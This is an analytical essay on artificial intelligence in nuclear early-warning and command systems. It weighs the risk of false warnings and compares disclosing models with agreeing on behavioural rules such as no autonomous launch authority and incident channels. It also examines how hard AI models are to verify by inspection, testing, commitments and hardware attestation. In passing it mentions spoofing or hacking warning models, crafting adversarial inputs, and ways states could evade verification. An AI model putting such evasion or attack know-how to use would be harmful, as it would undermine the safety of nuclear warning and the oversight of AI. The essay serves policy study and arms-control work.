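# AI in nuclear systems: negotiating rules of conduct instead of disclosing models

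## Nuclear warning systems, AI and the two kinds of agreement

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, support the leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects missile launches, mainly by satellite and radar. The United States is bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into this work, and analysts believe that Russia and China are doing the same. Each government therefore has reason to fear that a rival's software will one day report an attack that is not happening. States could respond by opening their systems to one another, or they could keep them closed and agree on rules of conduct: what machines may not do, whom to call when a warning looks strange, and what to explain afterwards.

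### From a launch to an order

The American system has to serve as the example because far more is public about it than about any other. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork of more than 250 components that has developed since the 1950s. Its operators work under a requirement called "always/never", which means that the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise.

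The first sign of a missile attack is heat from the rocket motor, which burns for the first few minutes of flight. Infrared satellites detect it within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. These radars report later than the satellites because they cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon.

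US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, issued an instruction in 2011 on what should happen to these reports. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under freedom-of-information law. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. Operators first pick out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare ("detection"). They then work out whether the launch threatens the United States, its forces or its allies ("discrimination"), and pass the result to command centres ("notification"). NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, validates the event and warns both governments. Officers from the warning centre join National Event and National Threat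 conferences, and the assessment goes to the president.

Only the president can order a nuclear strike. STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send the order as a coded message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Command aircraft can send it if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. A submarine can fire from much closer, and public estimates of its missiles' flight time usually range from about 10 to 15 minutes. Detection, radar confirmation, assessment, the conference, the decision and the transmission of the order must all happen within that time if the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land. The president may have around ten minutes to decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile. If a submarine fires at the capital, its missile may land only a few minutes after the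 radar report.

A state has to decide that fast only if it has chosen a posture called launch on warning, which allows retaliation after an attack is detected and before it lands. This posture appeals to states because missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a government that waits may lose them. The alternative is to rely on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which submarines at sea provide better than silos do. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning may leave leaders only minutes, while in other scenarios they may have days or weeks. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries less about a machine launching the weapons than about false confidence in what leaders see on their screens, which is nearly all they have to go on under launch on warning.

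### Why one sensor is not enough

A false warning is a report of an attack that is not taking place, whatever its cause. Several have occurred since the Cold War began, and the main American safeguard against them is a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the official definition, which says the assessment draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". In practice, these are infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight reflected off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives radar nothing to track.

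To illustrate the rule's benefit, suppose the satellite and radar systems each raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance that both occur on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But that chance rises towards one in a thousand when a single fault can mislead both systems.

According to the STRATCOM instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but lowering it reduces their ability to catch real events, and the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Different users also want different settings. Commanders in a region within range of short-range missiles accept more false reports to get faster warning, whereas warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous. Both services use the same infrared satellites, so, as Hayes points out, bad data from the satellites or a cyberattack on them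 could affect both at once.

In peacetime, the instruction also requires an operator in the regional warning system to take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against slips. In a crisis or war, the site commander may relax this safeguard and require only one action.

### Where AI enters

Computers have helped to watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s, when the United States linked its air-defence centres in one of the first computer networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from many examples, is newer, and five parts of the chain could use it.

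Detection is the most obvious use of AI in nuclear warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to cut false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other proposals would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. All of these could make false warnings rarer.

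Data fusion combines reports from many sensors into one picture. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Fusion can conflict with dual phenomenology, because if one model merges the infrared and radar data before any person has looked at them separately, an error in that model could look like agreement between two independent sensors. Designers can avoid this by having the system assess each stream separately before combining them, but someone has to require them to do so.

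Decision support covers tools that summarise a situation, compare options or recommend a response. Agahi distinguishes recognising a launch, which software may do well, from judging whether the launch is a real threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. According to *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), AI could find targets, weigh factors such as weather and defences, and speed up changes to a strike plan. In communications, it could get orders to the forces faster and help links survive jamming.

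A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, expect that fear of missing a stealthy first strike will push states to adopt more automation, and to adopt it faster. The term "AI warning anomaly" is broader and covers any unexpected or unexplained output of a warning system in which AI processes or combines the data. The output may be a false warning, a missed track or a correct result that nobody can explain, and the operators may not know which during the event.

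### What officials have confirmed, and what analysts infer

Most of what governments have said on the record comes from STRATCOM. In October 2024 its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told a defence intelligence conference that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions (*AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In the same speech, he confirmed that the United States was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" for time-sensitive scenarios (also covered in *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*, 404 Media). He also called for research into cascading effects and unexpected behaviour in AI models.

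By March 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was describing AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" in analysing and interpreting large data streams. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) presents this statement alongside the one from 2024. The tools had moved from development into regular use. But STRATCOM plans, monitors and gathers intelligence as well as handling warnings, so Correll's statement does not show that the warning chain includes a machine-learning model.

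Outside experts disagree about how far AI has moved into nuclear systems, partly because they draw the boundary of NC3 in different places. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making, but thought it was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. The first judgement is hard to reconcile with Cotton's decision-support tools unless "directly" is read very narrowly, and the Pentagon's 2026 fusion plan makes it harder still to defend. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, with some progress in protecting NC3 from cyberattack. On the available evidence, AI already shapes information that could reach an American president in a crisis, but its exact place in the early-warning system is not public.

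There is less evidence about other countries. Russia inherited Perimetr, also called Dead Hand, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. Wehsener and colleagues describe it as potentially capable of fully automated decisions, though people generally remain involved in its operation. Perimetr dates from the Cold War, so its existence is weak evidence about whether Russia now uses machine learning in early warning.

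The same researchers point to China's growing early-warning network, satellites from Chinese technology companies that process data on board with AI chips, and military research on recognising patterns in satellite data. They conclude that China will probably build such advances into its NC3 and that these will improve its ability to launch on warning. The forecast is reasonable, but the evidence concerns what China could do and does not establish what it has installed.

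Su and colleagues note that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition covers a whole set of infrastructure and functions. The two governments could therefore both promise to limit "AI in NC3" but have different systems in mind.

### Opening the system or agreeing on conduct

The purpose of any agreement on AI in nuclear warning systems is strategic stability, which Su and colleagues define as a situation where no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. A faulty warning system most directly creates the first incentive, since a government that believes it is under attack may fire its missiles before it loses them. Suspicion about a rival's system can create both incentives.

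A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without cutting weapons. CBMs on AI can take very different forms, and Wehsener and colleagues found it unclear whether future rules should apply to the technology itself or to how states use it.

In model disclosure, one state gives another access to an AI system's code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, test results or known weaknesses. A behavioural rule is a commitment to do or refrain from doing something, which a state can spell out without revealing how its systems work. The two kinds of agreement also differ in verification, the ways of checking that the other side keeps its word.

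| | Model disclosure | Behavioural rules |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must reveal | Code, weights, data, test results or known weaknesses | Its commitments, its contact points and some facts about an incident |
| What a rival could check | How the disclosed model behaves in tests; much less easily, whether the same model is in service | Whether calls and explanations arrive; much less easily, whether a machine has launch authority |
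| Which failure it addresses | A hidden flaw, before it produces a false warning | A launch that no person decided on, or a rival's misreading of a false warning |

Neither kind of agreement can replace the other. A hotline does not fix a bad model, and even a thorough peacetime inspection cannot tell an officer why the other side's forces have just gone on alert.

Three behavioural rules matter most. The first, no autonomous launch authority, bars any machine from deciding on or ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Several governments have already made similar pledges to keep humans in control. The second is an incident channel, a designated link through which one state tells another about an accident or malfunction, which could include an AI warning anomaly. The third is a post-incident exchange, a structured explanation of a false warning after it has been resolved.

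The American military already requires something similar of its own personnel. Under the 2011 instruction, a regional warning unit that releases a false report must immediately send a cancellation message and correct the record on a voice conference with the other users. An incident channel would let one state send such corrections to another. Hayes goes further, proposing that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with each other as a minimum step towards meeting their duty under the laws of war to avoid a nuclear war.

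The released document gives some idea of what a state might disclose. It describes the stages of a warning, defines a false report and explains how to cancel one, but the censors blacked out the ten measures STRATCOM uses to judge how well the regional system performs. The precedent is limited, because the instruction was seven years old when it came out and a research group had to request it. Giving a current version to Moscow or Beijing would be a much larger step.

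## Strategic theory: why states hide nuclear software and sensor weaknesses

The ten performance measures that censors blacked out of STRATCOM's warning instruction would help a foreign government judge whether the system was safe, but they would also help a government that wanted to defeat it.

### How proof of safety helps an attacker

Suppose a government wants to convince a rival that its launch-detection software will not mistake sunlight for a missile. An error rate alone would not persuade the rival, so the government shares test results showing the sun angles, cloud types and sensor settings at which the software starts to fail. The rival's planners now know which conditions to imitate to produce false tracks. They may also learn how much interference blinds the sensors, or how to make a launch look like noise to the software.

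The training data for an AI warning model would reveal still more. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train such a model on simulated attacks because no large record of real ones exists. Anyone who saw the simulations could work out which kinds of attack the developers had left out. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, also warns that adversaries could spoof or hack such models.

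A failure to warn of an attack weakens a state's second-strike capability. The state may lose its silo missiles, as well as the leader and command centres that send orders to its submarines.

An exposed weakness can take a long time to repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recounts how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. A flaw in a warning model might take less time to fix, because engineers can retrain software faster than a navy can rebuild its listening equipment. They would still have to test the new version before relying on it, and a weakness in a satellite or radar may remain until the state replaces the hardware.

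A rival that found a flaw could help by reporting it, but may prefer to keep it secret. According to East German intelligence sources that Green and Long cite, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. It did not hint at the programme to Moscow, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. A state that discovered a blind spot while inspecting a rival's warning model would also be tempted to keep it secret.

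A secret may also spread beyond the government that first receives it. What Washington showed Moscow might reach Beijing or Pyongyang through espionage or as a favour between partners. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem as part of an exchange about when states should reveal secret military technology.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

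Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit an arms race, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

They work this out in a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will keep to the deal if

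[s + m × (1 − s)] × V ≥ s × W − c

Here s is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. V is the value of the deal, which the cheater loses whether it is caught or succeeds, because a state that succeeds will show off its new power. W is the value of a successful build-up, and c is its cost. With invented values of s = 0.2, V = 10, W = 40 and c = 1, the left side is 2 + 8m and the right side is 7, so monitoring must catch at least 62.5% of build-ups that have not yet succeeded.

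This sets the minimum detection rate. The maximum depends on the monitoring state, which learns more about its rival's defences as inspections become more thorough. At some point it would gain more by using that knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. If that point is a detection rate of 80%, the two states can settle on any rate between 62.5% and 80%. If it is 50%, no rate suits both.

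The great powers faced both situations between the world wars. They limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could count ships that took years to build in the open. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain also worried that if France saw how low the stocks were, it might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

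Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the thing to be checked is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. An AI warning model is a hard case on all four counts. Engineers can copy or alter it in moments, much of it may resemble commercial software, and it runs inside some of a state's most secret installations. Inspectors in a missile factory might be able to look at one product without seeing others, but the warning model they would need to check is itself the secret.

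The theory deals with limits on weapons, though, where one side may want to cheat. A state has less reason to deceive others about the safety of its warning software, because a false warning would endanger its own people too. A rival should therefore need less proof than it would for a missile treaty, but supplying that proof would be just as risky for the state.

### What states choose to reveal

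*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when it could be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. An earlier article by Green and Long illustrates this with the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983. The Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio because they proved that Moscow was lying. Listening to low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

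A specific flaw in a warning model fails both tests. The state may have no second system that avoids the flaw, and a rival might exploit it with only a cheap decoy or a change of flight path. The fact that a human must approve every launch passes easily, since an adversary can do very little with that information.

States can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union see that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it misleading information about the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, similarly argues that a navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical data to itself. This is easier with strength than with safety, because one successful test shot proves that a missile can reach its target, while no single demonstration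 can prove that a warning system won't raise false alarms.

### A simple disclosure model

A rough calculation brings these considerations together. Let G be the gain from reassuring a rival, p the chance that somebody exploits what the state discloses, and L the loss if that happens. The state should disclose only if

G > p × L

L depends heavily on the state's force. A hypothetical state has 1,000 warheads, 600 of them on submarines at sea, and its leaders think that 100 surviving warheads would deter any attacker. If its warning system fails, it may lose the 400 on land and still have six times what it needs. A second state has 50 warheads, all on land, and expects 5 to survive a surprise attack when it needs 20. If its warning system fails, it could lose its deterrent.

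The figures below are invented. They put gains and losses on one scale, on which 100 stands for the loss of the whole deterrent.

| Case | G | p | L | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large force opens its model | 5 | 20% | 10 | 2 | Disclose |
| Small force opens its model | 5 | 20% | 80 | 16 | Keep secret |
| Large force opens its model, but the rival is mostly unconvinced | 1.5 | 20% | 10 | 2 | Keep secret |
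| Small force states a rule and names a contact point | 2 | 2% | 80 | 1.6 | Disclose |

Disclosing its model would be a net gain for the large force but a net loss for the small one, even though both have the same potential gain and the same chance of exploitation. The large force would break even at a 50% chance of exploitation, and the small force at about 6%.

Even the state with the large force has reasons to hesitate. Disclosure does little to reassure a rival that doubts what it sees, and it is unclear whether an inspection could prove anything about an AI model. The risk also grows with the number of potential enemies. If three states obtain the disclosure and each has an independent 20% chance of exploiting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The expected loss rises to 4.9, which almost cancels the original gain of 5.

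The last row shows why a state that would never share its code may accept a behavioural rule. But the margin is thin. If the chance of exploitation were 3%, the expected loss would be 2.4, and the state with the small force would refuse this option too. A contact point reveals little, but a rival could still learn something about a state's sensors from how quickly it calls and what it calls about.

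### Weak forces and risky automation

The states with the most to lose from disclosure may also be the ones whose systems most need checking. Horowitz argues that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A secure state can wait for a person to check again, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders within minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to do this.

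Under the disclosure model, Pakistan or North Korea would therefore have good reason not to explain how an automated warning system worked, even though its neighbours would have good reason to ask.

The prediction is still untested, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence to settle it. A large arsenal does not guarantee caution. Russia has one of the two largest in the world, yet its president has spoken of developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear payload, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia seeing its conventional forces as inferior to America's and so relying more on nuclear weapons. But even a vulnerable state may keep unreliable software away from its most important decisions, because leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want weapons that work.

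AI could also change which states feel secure. If drones and pattern-recognition software could follow mobile missile launchers in real time, or sensor networks could track submarines through narrow seas, disclosing a weakness would be more dangerous for a state whose forces look survivable today. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. An attacker would have to find many launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and underwater vehicles have limited power and poor communications. But a cautious government may still plan for the possibility and therefore say less about its warning system.

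A state may also not know what it would be giving away. Horowitz describes how users of many technologies at first trust them too much, then too little, and finally about as much as their performance warrants. A state that disclosed a warning model in the first stage could reveal flaws to its rival that its own engineers had not yet found. It cannot estimate p or L with any confidence, and most governments will respond to that uncertainty by withholding the model.

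Behavioural rules do not avoid this problem entirely. A promise that no machine will order a launch reveals almost nothing, but it requires a state to give up an option. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the most reluctant to make it, since leaders who fear that an attack will kill them before they can retaliate may think an automatic trigger is worth the risk.

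### Coded locks: sharing the idea and keeping the design

In 1962 the United States publicly described a safeguard on its nuclear weapons, which seems to contradict the case for secrecy. The safeguard, a permissive action link (PAL), is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. Washington wanted Moscow to adopt the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans.

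RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for AI and describes the United States as having shared the technology with the Soviet Union. But the public record still contains very little about how American locks work inside. Someone trying to break into a weapon needs the code, or knowledge of the wiring and of the mechanism that responds to tampering, and is not helped by the idea that a weapon should not arm without a code. The United States could therefore publicise the concept at almost no risk and keep the implementation secret.

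The precedent is also narrower than it looks, because Washington recommended a safeguard to its rival without asking Soviet engineers to examine American warheads and confirm that the locks worked. The benefit depended only on the Soviet Union fitting good locks of its own, whether or not it trusted American ones. A modern equivalent might be advice that a data-fusion system should assess infrared and radar data separately before combining them. Any nuclear-armed state could follow this advice without learning how well another state's system performs.

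Pakistan's case shows that a state may distrust an offer of devices, rather than just the concept behind them. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. According to press reports in 2007, Pakistani officials suspected that American devices in their warheads might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapons. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, but the fear makes sense for a country with a small arsenal. A state that installs a foreign lock has to trust the supplier about what is in it, which it would not have to do if it built the lock itself from a shared idea.

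RAND reports that US policymakers also worried that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. American experience gave this worry some basis. The US military resisted the locks for a long time, then accepted them partly because they allowed it to disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. An AI system with a good safety record could have the same effect if that record led a government to rely on it more heavily.

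The line between concept and implementation is harder to draw with AI. RAND gives the example of a test that measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which developers could also use to train a model to carry out such attacks. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Horowitz thinks the easiest confidence-building measures would be modern counterparts of the permissive action link, which improve safety without improving performance, but adds that how they would work technically is unclear. RAND advises leaving technical matters aside and discussing risk-management procedures and incident reporting, areas where China has practical experience because of requirements in its AI regulations.

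RAND also attributes part of the Soviet success to earlier contact between experts, and part of the failure with Pakistan and China to the lack of such contact. On that view, the current state of US–China relations is a bad sign. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security. Experts were still meeting unofficially in July 2026.

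### The case for more openness

Secrecy has a drawback that the simple model can obscure. A government that learns nothing about a rival's system will guess, and military planners tend to assume the worst.

Iraq is the clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to argue that Iraq was protecting the regime. Inspectors wanted to see sites that included Saddam's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Some American intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq was protecting the regime, but senior officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

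Refusing to discuss an AI warning system could mislead a rival in the same way. The owner may be hiding an ordinary weakness, while the rival concludes that a machine has launch authority or that the system is close to failure. The rival may then keep its own forces on higher alert, which gives the warning system more activity to misread. The gain from reassurance, G, should include the value of avoiding this spiral, which in a crisis could make G far larger than the 5 in the table. But Iraq also shows why this argument may not persuade the state that has to disclose. Saddam had much to gain from convincing Washington, but he still judged full inspections too dangerous.

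Openness beforehand would also make later explanations easier to believe. Horowitz notes how hard it is to signal that a software failure was an accident. A government that had already described the general design of its warning system, and the human checks on it, could more credibly attribute an alert to a malfunction.

Secrecy can also hurt the state that keeps it. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which participants without access to secret programmes had to take the programmes' performance on trust, a practice one of the game designers called "magic pixie dust". Very few officials have a complete picture of these programmes. If a government guards the flaws of its warning model that closely, the people advising the president in a crisis may not know about them.

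States have sometimes reduced the trade-off by redesigning the inspection. In the early 1980s, during talks on banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. In the second round of talks, the United States devised a sensor, for use at a single production site, that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that much of their military's resistance was meant to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Both governments knew that the arrangement could miss some violations. An AI inspector would have a harder task, because the sensor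 only had to distinguish one physical object from another.

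## Technical evidence: what inspecting an AI model could prove

If a state accepted the military risk and opened its launch-detection model to a rival, inspectors would spend some weeks in a secure room with the code, weights, training data and test results. They would learn a lot about that set of files, but much less about the system that would be running in a crisis.

### What the files would show

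The code would show which sensor readings go into the model and what happens to its output. Inspectors could see whether the software assesses infrared and radar data separately before combining them, and whether an operator has to confirm a track before it goes to a command centre. In conventional software, they could also follow the rules programmers wrote to get from an input to a result. Machine learning makes this much harder. Avin and Amadae (2019) write in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that developers cannot scrutinise the learned behaviour as closely as the learning procedure.

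With a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, inspectors could run the model on any input they liked. But Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people generally cannot turn the weights into comprehensible rules by examining them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to do this. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

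Inspectors could find gaps in the training data, such as a missile type or a season with few examples. They would then know where to test the model, but not how it would perform there. It may work well, or it may fail suddenly and badly, which Hruby and Miller (2021) call "brittle failure" in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Inspectors could also repeat the developers' tests and confirm the scores, but those scores apply only to the inputs tested.

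Some errors would come from the data a model receives rather than from anything in its files. In 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic exercise supplies the same data that an attack would. Inspectors could have studied such a model for months without finding a fault, because it would have been working as designed.

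### Lin's argument against verification

Arms control has mostly dealt with things the other side can see. Satellites can watch a state build silos and submarines or test missiles. Lin argues that AI is different because the work happens out of sight, and that on-site visits would add little. Inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined adversary could fairly easily disguise that code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

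To confirm that the launch-detection model they had studied was the deployed version, for example, inspectors would have to compare it with the software on a working computer inside a warning centre. Even if the host allowed this, its engineers could install a new version the next day. They might have a good reason, such as a new satellite or a new type of missile to recognise, but the inspectors' findings would apply only to the old version. The host might also run a second system in another building without the inspectors' knowledge.

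Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They divide the task into four parts: checking that declared models are what the state claims, that they have the required properties, that known data centres are doing only declared work, and that no data centres are hidden. A state trying to cheat would target the weakest part. States could cover each part with several independent methods, including security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, interviews and whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give states confidence, although cheats could probably get round the chip-based and network-based methods until research advances.

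However, their proposals cover AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and may not extend to small models with a narrow purpose. A launch detector may need only a few computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates, based on a single open analysis, that outsiders could detect a hidden site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years. Finding smaller sites may be possible with more effort, but a warning model could run in one room of a military base that is already full of computers. Whistleblowers would also be less likely to expose it, because few people would need to know about it.

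Lin's argument is strongest for the agreements it was mainly about, in which states give up AI that would help them destroy a rival's forces, because each side could gain from cheating. The incentive to cheat is weaker for warning software, but the rival cannot be sure of that, and even an honest state updates its software. The argument also applies to behavioural rules. Inspecting computers would not prove that a human makes the launch decision, so a rule of that kind has to be worth having without proof.

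### The arithmetic of clean tests

Inspectors who cannot read the weights can still test the model, but they would need a very large number of tests. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

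p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

A warning system needs a failure rate as low as one in a million because it runs continuously. If each minute of sensor data counts as one trial, that rate means a false warning about every two years. Three million clean minutes take 5.7 years to collect. To show that a system produces fewer than one false warning per century, its owner would need about 300 years of clean operation.

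A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the inspectors would need 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. Engineers would presumably repair the fault, but the repaired model is a new model, so strictly speaking the count starts again, as it does after every update.

### Why real warning data make this worse

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the system will meet in service. Successive minutes of satellite data are not independent, because they show the same clouds in nearly the same sunlight, so a thousand images of one sunset may provide little more evidence than a single image.

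The mix of test conditions matters even more. Suppose that only one trial in 10,000 resembles a crisis, with aircraft on alert, missile units moving and perhaps some jamming. Three million trials then include 300 crisis trials. If the model passes every trial, the upper bound on its failure rate in a crisis is 3/300, or 1%. The inspectors could truthfully report an overall failure rate below one in a million and still be unable to rule out a failure on one crisis input in a hundred.

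Missed attacks are even harder to test for, because the shortage of real examples limits both the training data and the tests. Hruby and Miller note that data exist on the signatures of missile launches, though developers may have to add simulations for newer or less tested missiles. There are few data on failures of early-warning systems.

A computer could run three million simulated trials fairly quickly. These would show how high the failure rate could be inside the simulation, but if its designers had left out a rare type of cloud, another three million trials would not reveal the omission. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against an enemy who chooses inputs deliberately. Avin and Amadae describe how attackers can craft inputs that reliably make a trained model give the wrong answer.

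Testing can take far fewer trials if a system keeps its sensors separate. Suppose the infrared and radar detectors each pass 3,000 clean trials, which puts each failure rate below about one in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the chance that both fail together is below about one in a million, and showing this takes 6,000 trials instead of three million. The confidence falls to roughly 90%, because either bound could be wrong. These tests cannot establish independence, which has to come from the design. A general description of how the system combines its sensors might therefore reassure a rival more than a copy of the weights.

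### Commitments, trusted chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove some facts about a file without showing it. In the simplest, called a commitment, a state puts its model through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the string to its rival. The rival cannot reconstruct the model from the string. If the state later produces the model, the rival can hash it and check whether the strings match, since changing even one weight would produce a different string.

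Perry and Zhukov (2025) apply this to warheads in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Each warhead would have a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever the warhead is moved or serviced, and the other side could ask to see selected entries. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so it stays secure as long as one of them does. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The passport cannot guarantee that its entries are true. For that, Perry and Zhukov rely on each state's own inventory records, and argue that states keep these accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous.

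A state could keep a similar chain for its warning model and add an entry at each update. After a false warning, it could open the entry that applied at the time and show which version it had declared. This would prove that the state had not altered that version afterwards, but not that the warning system had been running it.

Hardware attestation is a way to check what software is running. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. A rival could compare this measurement with the commitment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown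 of less than 7% from using this method on a language model with eight billion parameters.

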